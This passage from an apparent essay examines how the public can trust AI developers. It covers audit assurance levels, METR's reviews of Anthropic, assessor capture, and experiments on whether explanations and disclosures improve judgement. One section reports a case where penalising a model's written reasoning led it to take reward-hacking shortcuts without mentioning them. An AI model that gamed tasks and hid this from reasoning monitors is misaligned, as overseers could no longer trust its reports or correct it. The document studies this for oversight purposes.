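| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says that its safety staff can stop a launch. An auditor at the lowest level might read the written policy. One with more access might interview the staff and look for a launch they had stopped. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to be sure that nobody had coached the staff or forged the records. How much access an auditor needs depends on the level. The kinds that Brundage and colleagues list include the insides of models, training methods, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions, and interviews.

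Since nobody can yet reach the top two levels, no audit available today can rule out a serious and competent attempt to deceive the auditors. Readers who trust a favourable audit are still assuming that the company made no such attempt.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a sound judgement about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. A model might refuse every dangerous request in testing while the company guards the model's weights so badly that a thief could copy them and remove the refusals. Companies also use models internally that they haven't yet released or never will, and an audit of public products would miss those models.

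They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which happens often because developers replace their models every few months.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI or would like to, so they would benefit from more auditing. Their claim that audits are needed therefore deserves close scrutiny. There is less reason to doubt their account of how limited existing audits are, because it doesn't make their own work look good.

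### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews give outsiders an unusually good chance to see how an assessor works.

The early reviews were mixed. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the company's evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. In May, METR did not think a different Anthropic report adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research.

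The October review concerned misalignment, here meaning models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

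A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out the most useful part, which is why the risk is low. Risk that is low because a company has good safeguards may stay low as the models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, each improvement makes the finding less reassuring.

METR's next major finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment behind this finding, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews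 and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

METR was candid about how uncertain this was. Its main calculation gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this was also substantially uncertain. Much of this uncertainty does not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which fairly summarises the central estimate but omits that the figure could be 1.3 or 3.

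If the central estimate is right, October's reassurance about limited capabilities will go out of date in about half the time expected from past progress.

METR also questioned the public version of Anthropic's August report, which described the acceleration as less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

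The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't a lie. But the company's policy required extra measures at a threshold of two, and readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to that threshold. Only somebody who had seen both versions could point this out, which is a strong argument for having outside assessors.

### When the assessor can't show its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. The public therefore received a conclusion and had to take METR's word for much of the evidence behind it.

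Readers can learn little about Anthropic's honesty from the redactions. An explanation of why a company's research has sped up could help its rivals speed up theirs, so both trustworthy and untrustworthy companies would want to keep it private. The terms of the redaction matter more. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't had the right to disclose this, readers might have mistaken the remaining evidence for all of it.

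How much an assessor's bare conclusion should count depends on how likely the assessor is to be *captured*, meaning that it has come to serve the company it assesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound assessor says "low risk" in 95 per cent of cases where the risk is low and in 5 per cent of cases where it isn't, while a captured assessor always says "low risk". If there is a 10 per cent chance that the assessor is captured, the public will hear "low risk" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 when the risk is low, and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6.

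| Chance that the assessor is captured | Likelihood ratio of "low risk", in favour of low risk | Likelihood ratio of "not low", in favour of higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 19 | 19 |
| 10 per cent | 6.6 | 19 |
| 30 per cent | 2.9 | 19 |

Doubts about an assessor's independence make its reassurances less credible but not its warnings, because an assessor captured by the developer wouldn't have given those warnings. When the evidence is public, other experts can expose a captured assessor by checking its reasoning. When it isn't, the more readers doubt the assessor, the less weight they have to give its reassurances.

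By this reasoning, METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement that risk was low. But it isn't always obvious which findings are unwelcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in the autumn of 2026, and some investors would welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's judgement that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's warning threshold by July is a better example of an unwelcome finding. Capture is also a matter of degree. An assessor might criticise a company's methods freely but never contradict its main conclusion. In both October and November, METR questioned parts of Anthropic's report while agreeing that catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what METR would publish, or what Anthropic would allow, if METR decided that the risk was high.

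Publishing everything would not have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this difficulty of interpretation is the deeper problem. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned to do well on such tests. Unlike accountants, who should reach nearly the same profit figure from the same books, AI assessors might reasonably disagree about the same files, so a reader who sees only one verdict can't tell how much of it is that assessor's judgement.

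Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public, so that other researchers can argue over it and standards can develop. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that some of it has to stay confidential and needs experts to interpret it. Each position seems right for different material. Details of how to speed up AI research are obviously valuable to competitors. Evidence that a model misbehaved is usually less valuable to them, so a company that withholds it needs some other reason, such as keeping attackers from learning where its monitoring is weak.

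### Six questions about an assessor

A reader who can't see the evidence can still ask about the arrangements under which the assessor worked. These were quite different for METR's October and November assessments, though both covered the same company and were only weeks apart.

| Question | October review of misalignment | November assessment of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR relies on donors; developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) | No payment from Anthropic, but free tokens |
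| Who chose the scope? | Anthropic's own report set the questions | METR made its own estimate, of one aspect of the company |
| What access did it have? | Anthropic's internal report and nothing else | Eleven weeks at the company, with interviews and internal data |
| Who could block publication? | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, and did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
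| Did it report bad news? | Yes, about the quality of the argument | Yes, about the August report |
| Who checks the assessor? | No official body | No official body |

The row on publication shows why the questions need to be read together. Anthropic had more power over the October review but didn't use it, whereas in November it had narrower rights and used them heavily. This is most likely because the October review, which METR called relatively lightweight, contained much less worth hiding. So a report without redactions isn't necessarily based on better information than a redacted one.

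A veto matters even when the company doesn't use it, because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed and can't know how many it quietly stopped. Assessors' terms seem to be improving. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like employees' and that METR would publish its results. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that Anthropic can't veto those publications, though according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

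Payment from the company being assessed is the most familiar conflict of interest, and METR has largely avoided it. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million over six months, and a supply of free tokens looks minor next to that sum. Donors can also bias an assessor, since those who give because they fear advanced AI may prefer alarming findings. A reader who discounts METR's reassurance because METR gets on well with Anthropic should also consider whether its funding biases it toward alarm.

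Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers. Accountants generally have to withdraw from auditing people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail that standard. He also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

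He is right about authority. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, so embedded evaluators have less power than the bank supervisors to whom Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared them. He is also right about staff, because two and a half people can examine only a small part of a large company. But an assessor that can't restrain a company can still inform the public. METR couldn't make Anthropic do anything about its August report, but it told the public how close the company's private figures came to the threshold. People trust METR too much if they rely on it to stop a dangerous launch, and too little if they ignore its findings because it can't stop one. The social ties do make capture more likely, so it is sensible to discount METR's reassurance somewhat, as in the table of likelihood ratios, and keep listening to its warnings.

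### Who checks the assessor

People who rely on an outside assessor still have to decide whether to trust the assessor. Someone who can't judge Anthropic has to judge METR instead, and if a second body vouches for METR, that body needs judging too. In August 2026, for example, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information. METR holds AI companies' secrets, but outsiders could check its account of its own security no better than they can check a developer's.

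Having to judge the assessor as well is less of a problem than it seems, partly because an assessor can be easier to judge than the developer. It makes fewer kinds of claims, publishes most of its work, and depends almost entirely on its reputation. If someone proved that METR had hidden a finding, its reviews would immediately lose most of their value, while a developer caught doing the same would still have a product to sell.

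Using several assessors can also limit the regress, provided they are independent. In the invented example with a 10 per cent chance of capture, one verdict of "low risk" has a likelihood ratio of 6.6. If two assessors reach that verdict, and their errors and chances of capture are unconnected, the ratio is 6.6 squared, or about 43. But if the two share the same friends and funders, so that either both are captured or neither is, both will say "low risk" with probability 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 = 0.912 when the risk is low and 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 = 0.102 when it isn't. The ratio is then only 8.9, so the second assessor adds very little.

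Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It helps that these organisations probably differ from METR in their staff, funding and social circles. They may have other conflicts of interest, and readers would want to know, for instance, how much business Accenture does with AI developers. They would also add more if they examined the same questions as METR, because assessors who each look at a different part of a company cover more of it but can't catch each other's mistakes.

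Using one assessor for several companies can also help readers compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside AI developers. If METR is too lenient, it may well be similarly lenient to all four, so readers could still learn which company is doing better. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

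Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal solution, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The AI version would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. This body would need oversight too, but its task would be narrower, and legislators already have some experience supervising regulators.

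### Certificates, licences and the choice of evaluator

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge leaves each company to choose which ones. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant evaluators access through private contracts and can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

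A company that chooses its own assessor can also shop for a favourable opinion. Suppose that 90 per cent of trustworthy companies and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones would pass any one assessment, so a trustworthy company is three times as likely to pass. If a company can secretly hire five assessors and publish only the best result, an untrustworthy one will get at least one pass 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and a trustworthy one almost always will. The trustworthy company is then only 1.2 times as likely to have a pass to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want assessors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between jobs in auditing and industry.

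Certification would let companies choose their own assessors, but only from those who had met a standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme run by the evaluation field itself, with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities such as security. A certificate is easy for non-experts to use, though people may assume it covers more than it does. Its value also depends on the standard, and a young field that certifies its own members has a reason to set a standard most of them can meet.

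A licence is stronger because practising without one is illegal, and a government can take it away. Licensing deters incompetence and gross dishonesty better than it deters friendly relationships with clients. Enron's auditors, whom O'Neill mentions as a stock example of untrustworthiness, were licensed accountants paid by their client. Licensing could also leave very few assessors in a field already short of them, which would make it harder to get the several independent opinions discussed in the previous section.

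American legislators have seen proposals for both approaches. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress as a variation on an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

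In early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal, and Anthropic's text had surfaced only as a leaked draft that the company had promised to revise. American developers could therefore still choose their own assessors, subject only to their own promises and state laws.

There is good experimental evidence that it matters who picks and pays the assessor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and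 the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The new system passed O'Neill's first test and, by making the reports more truthful, met a condition of the second.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from repeated measurements. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and assigning METR's work at random wouldn't be useful while so few organisations can do it. But auditors in the ordinary system needed official accreditation, and many of their reports were still false. A law that licensed AI evaluators but let each developer choose and pay its own could have the same weakness.

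## When transparency raises trust without improving judgement

The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under a scheme where other people repeated some of their measurements. AI companies more often respond to doubts by publishing more, including explanations of their products' answers, lists of known limits, labels and system cards. These can help outsiders judge a company, but they can also raise trust without improving anyone's judgement.

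### A test for inflated trust

Openness inflates trust when a disclosure raises people's trust whether or not its content is favourable, true or understood. Researchers could detect this with an experiment on two AI models, one good and one bad. They would randomly assign each participant to one of the models and to seeing either a disclosure about it or nothing. The table gives invented results for two kinds of disclosure, with trust measured from 0 to 1.

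| | No disclosure | Inflating disclosure | Informative disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the good model | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Trust in the bad model | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Difference between the models | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The inflating disclosure raises average trust but doesn't help people tell the models apart. A company that measured only average trust would wrongly choose it over the informative disclosure, which greatly improves people's judgement but slightly lowers their average trust.

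Results could also be mixed. If trust in the good model rose by 0.30 and trust in the bad one rose by 0.10, people would be better at telling them apart but would also trust the bad model more than before. It therefore helps to look at trust in the bad model separately.

If careless companies publish less often than careful ones, people can sensibly trust a company a little more just because it published something. Experiments that assign disclosures at random remove that connection, but participants may still react as they would in ordinary life. To find out how much the content matters, researchers could add a disclosure with the same length and layout but no useful information, and a false one that makes a bad model look good. They could also test comprehension, and pay participants for good decisions instead of relying only on their ratings.

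### Explanations that persuade

Most of the relevant experiments concern explanations of an AI's answers. Many are several years old and used much simpler models than today's, so they are better evidence about how people react to explanations than about any current product.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) came close to the ideal design in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by comparing an AI's right answers with its wrong ones. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that nobody could do best by following it blindly. Everyone who received advice saw how confident the AI was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that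 had most influenced its answer.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had become more willing to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, which is the test's criterion for inflated trust.

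The exception was the book reviews, where the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books, and that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, therefore came to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried giving an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in doubtful cases, but it didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw a version of these arguments written by a human expert still rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation improves people's judgement.

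An explanation may not even need content to raise trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted a well-known experiment in which researchers asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60 per cent of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the researcher gave only the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

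Eiband's team gave 30 people a mock diet app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

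Ten people per group is far too few for a firm conclusion, and all of them had a background in information technology. There is also evidence that poor explanations can lower trust, which counts against a general placebo effect. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, and that the explanations changed people's estimates independently of the accuracy they had observed.

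### Accurate explanations that mislead

An explanation can mislead even when it is largely accurate. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They designed it to use race and gender, which law students had told them such a model should ignore. They then wrote three sets of simple rules to imitate the model, each matching at least 97 per cent of its decisions.

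A set of rules can imitate the model without mentioning race because other facts about a person are correlated with race. A postcode, for example, may reveal a lot about someone's race. The researchers randomly assigned 41 law students to see either the model or one of the imitations, and asked whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
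|---|---|
| The model itself, which used race and gender | 9.1 per cent |
| Rules that mentioned race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10 per cent |
| Rules that mentioned none of these | 70 per cent |
| Rules that mentioned relevant criminal history but not race or gender | 88 per cent |

These students were paying attention to the content, since they rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the rules and mostly accepted it when they didn't. Their reasoning was sensible, but someone else had chosen what they saw. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss.

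The experiment included no good model, so it can't show how well the students would have told good models from bad ones. But it shows that people can trust a bad model because of a disclosure that is accurate by the usual measure. An AI company could do something similar by publishing twelve true test results and leaving out a thirteenth.

Readers may be harder to mislead when they can choose the questions. When another six participants could ask for different views of the model, such as its decisions about defendants of different races, only one trusted it, though six people is a very small sample.

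### Seeing how a model works

Even a complete and truthful disclosure can make people worse at noticing mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see exactly how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same price.

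People who could see how the two-fact model worked were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who couldn't see how the eight-fact model worked followed theirs, even though they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

The researchers had also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see this calculation stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

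Later experiments suggest that the problem was too much information. In one, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the researchers pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and participants who saw the workings did almost as well as those who didn't. A company could likewise put the most surprising or worrying results first in a long safety report.

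Many researchers now doubt that explanations are the best way to earn users' trust. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and nearly 50 colleagues argue that explanations added to a complex model afterwards often don't reflect what it computes. They recommend that qualified experts test a system's outputs and certify its performance instead. The public would still have to judge whether to trust the certificate.

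### Limits and labels

If explanations can be too persuasive, one possible remedy is to tell people what a system does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 British adults and an AI that estimates whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. Before using the AI, one group received little information about its performance. A second group saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

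Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions. The group that had learned about the AI's limits trusted the predictions more, with an average rating of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for the group with little information. The effects of the favourable and unfavourable examples did not detectably differ.

The evidence that this trust was inflated is mixed. The fifth group received more information of every kind, and its trust was not significantly different from that of the group that saw one example of each type. People may have taken the warning as a sign of honesty, or felt better informed. The higher trust may also have been no less accurate, since each group's average trust was not significantly different from the AI's accuracy on the cases people saw. On a general trust questionnaire, the differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's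 prior attitudes and knowledge.

Trust was also no better calibrated at the end of the 15 cases than at the beginning, perhaps because nobody told participants which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues concluded that calibration depended more on which cases people saw than on the introduction. Differences between sets of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust in the predictions was from the AI's measured performance, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the calculation itself, because some of the performance measures also differed between the sets. For the raw trust ratings, the figures were much closer, at 6.4 per cent for the sets of cases and 5.4 per cent for the introduction.

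Most people will never study an AI system's limits, so some researchers prefer labels. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) argues that a certification label could tell ordinary users that qualified auditors have examined an AI and found it trustworthy. He and his colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about such labels. The labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, for both low-stakes and high-stakes purposes. Interviewees thought labels could ease their worries about privacy more readily than their worries about an AI's performance.

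The survey used hypothetical scenarios, so it couldn't show whether labels help people distinguish good systems from bad ones. Whether they do depends mostly on how strict the certifier is. If nearly every applicant gets a label, the extra trust is inflated. Scharowski wants trust to match what a system deserves and argues that people should keep some distrust of untrustworthy AI. A good labelling scheme should therefore make people more wary of unlabelled systems, and a study could check this by measuring trust in those systems too.

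### When explanations help

Explanations do improve judgement in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people follow bad advice partly because checking it takes effort. In its five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

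In the first study, highlighting the route did not change how many wrong answers people accepted on small and medium mazes, but it reduced the number on the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that large alone is slow, and checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker. On a small maze, people can find the exit almost as easily as they can check the route.

The later studies supported the same idea. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, such as a route drawn on the maze instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right". They also accepted fewer when a right answer earned them more money. This suggests that misplaced trust is avoidable, and that people will check a claim if checking is easy enough and the result matters to them.

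The highlighted route also satisfies the causal definition of warranted trust, because it looked different when the AI was wrong. But the researchers guaranteed this by drawing every false route through a wall. A company that wants to hide a flaw has no reason to make it visible. The bail rules in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment were just as easy to read as a maze, but they gave the students no comparable sign of error.

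*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in it. So the content of a disclosure can matter a great deal, particularly when people can compare it with their own experience. They can do this with claims about a chatbot's answers, but rarely with a company's claim about biological weapons.

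### Why people punish honest disclosure

Honest disclosure can also reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines what happens when people admit that they used AI in their work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the admission reduced trust in all 13 of the study's experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16 per cent. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as with a note that a human had reviewed the work, and when participants were familiar with AI.

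In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) list other studies, on news tasks and credibility, that found similar penalties, and one on advertising that found effects in both directions. They note that all this evidence comes from the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

In a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to people's expectations about human work. Someone who admits using AI seems to depart from normal practice, be less committed to the job, and produce work that is less authentically their own. An experiment with short written scenarios and a replication supported this account. Schilke also gives a simpler explanation in Ober's article, that the credit people earn for being open can be smaller than the penalty for what they reveal.

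Some loss of trust in people who disclose using AI may be reasonable. A student who wants her professor's own judgement of her essay has learned something relevant if a machine graded it. The mistake is to compare the person who discloses with an imaginary person who has nothing to disclose. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 designers use AI and 30 of them admit it. Of the 70 who say nothing, 30 (about 43 per cent) also use AI. A client who assumes that silent designers work without AI trusts them too much, and the honest designers lose work to some who use AI without saying so.

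The loss of trust that follows admitting AI use gives people a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by somebody else damages trust even more than admitting it, so the best choice for a selfish person depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a designer loses 20 points of trust by admitting AI use and 30 by being exposed. If the chance of exposure is *q*, a designer who stays silent loses 30*q* points on average, so silence is the better choice whenever *q* is below two thirds. If clients reduced the penalty for admitting it to 6 points, admitting it would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 20 per cent.

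These experiments tested people and firms that use AI, not developers admitting faults in their own models. But a developer deciding whether to publish an incident probably faces a similar incentive. An incident is evidence of poor control, so the public shouldn't ignore it to encourage candour. People can, however, judge a silent company by the incidents it has probably had, and treat a discovered cover-up much more severely than a prompt report. Outside assessors and protected whistleblowers also make honesty more attractive, because they make hidden incidents more likely to be exposed.

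### Penalties on what people can see

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which Google published on 13 October, gives an example of how punishing disclosure can make it less reliable. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour, such as shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. While training one model, Google penalised shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

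Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was largely solved. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training can reinforce both. Google cited the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

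Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company has 100 safety incidents a year and reports 80 of them, and its managers then start to receive bonuses for lower numbers. The next year it reports 40. That figure could mean that staff prevented half the incidents, or that there were still 100 and staff described more of them as minor faults.

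To count the shortcuts that the model didn't mention, Google must have had some way to identify them without relying on the model's own account. Outsiders need something similar to tell whether a fall in reported incidents reflects a fall in actual ones, such as an assessor who examines a random sample of the company's logs. The sample is useful only if the company can't choose it or adjust its records to fit the sample.

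The comparison has limits, because training changes a model far more directly than public criticism changes a company, and companies also have laws, employees and reputations to consider. Still, a public that punishes every admission and never looks for what companies leave out is applying roughly the penalty that Google applied by mistake.

### What makes openness useful

O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures that transparency removes secrecy but doesn't necessarily reduce deception, which does more damage to trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may choose evasive or uninformative words. She thought it more important to give audiences information they can check.

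She later belonged to the group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which set four conditions for useful openness: information should be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. The group had scientific data in mind, but the conditions also suit a system card. Suppose a card contains this invented claim: "The model scored 62 per cent on our virology test, below our threshold of concern."

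| Condition | What readers need | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | To find the result without special permission or a long search | It appears only in an appendix, or the company publishes it weeks after release |
| Intelligible | To understand what the score means | The company doesn't explain what the test measures or how well virologists do on it |
| Usable | To apply the result to their own decision | The company tested an earlier version of the model, or tested it without tools that customers can use |
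| Assessable | To judge whether the claim is true and supports the conclusion | The company leaves out the number of attempts, the reason for the threshold, or who ran the test |

A card can meet some of these conditions and fail the others. Publishing it online makes it accessible, which is the easiest condition for a company to meet and to advertise. A clear summary makes it intelligible. Neither helps readers notice a false or selective claim, and the experiments with bail rules suggest that a clear, selective account may be especially persuasive. Assessability matters most for warranted trust, but developers often neglect it, judging by how few of their claims outsiders can directly verify.

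The conditions also depend on the reader, and one document probably can't serve both a biologist and a legislator well. The biologist may be able to assess the virology result from a technical appendix that means nothing to the legislator. The legislator could use a shorter statement of what the company decided, what result would have changed its decision, and which independent expert has checked the evidence.

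The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a deeper objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021). Experts often have good reasons that people can't understand without years of training. If experts must justify everything to the public, they may invent simpler reasons that the public will accept, which is the sort of deception O'Neill feared. Nguyen thinks they may also do something worse and stop acting on reasons they can't explain, which would keep their statements honest but harm their work.

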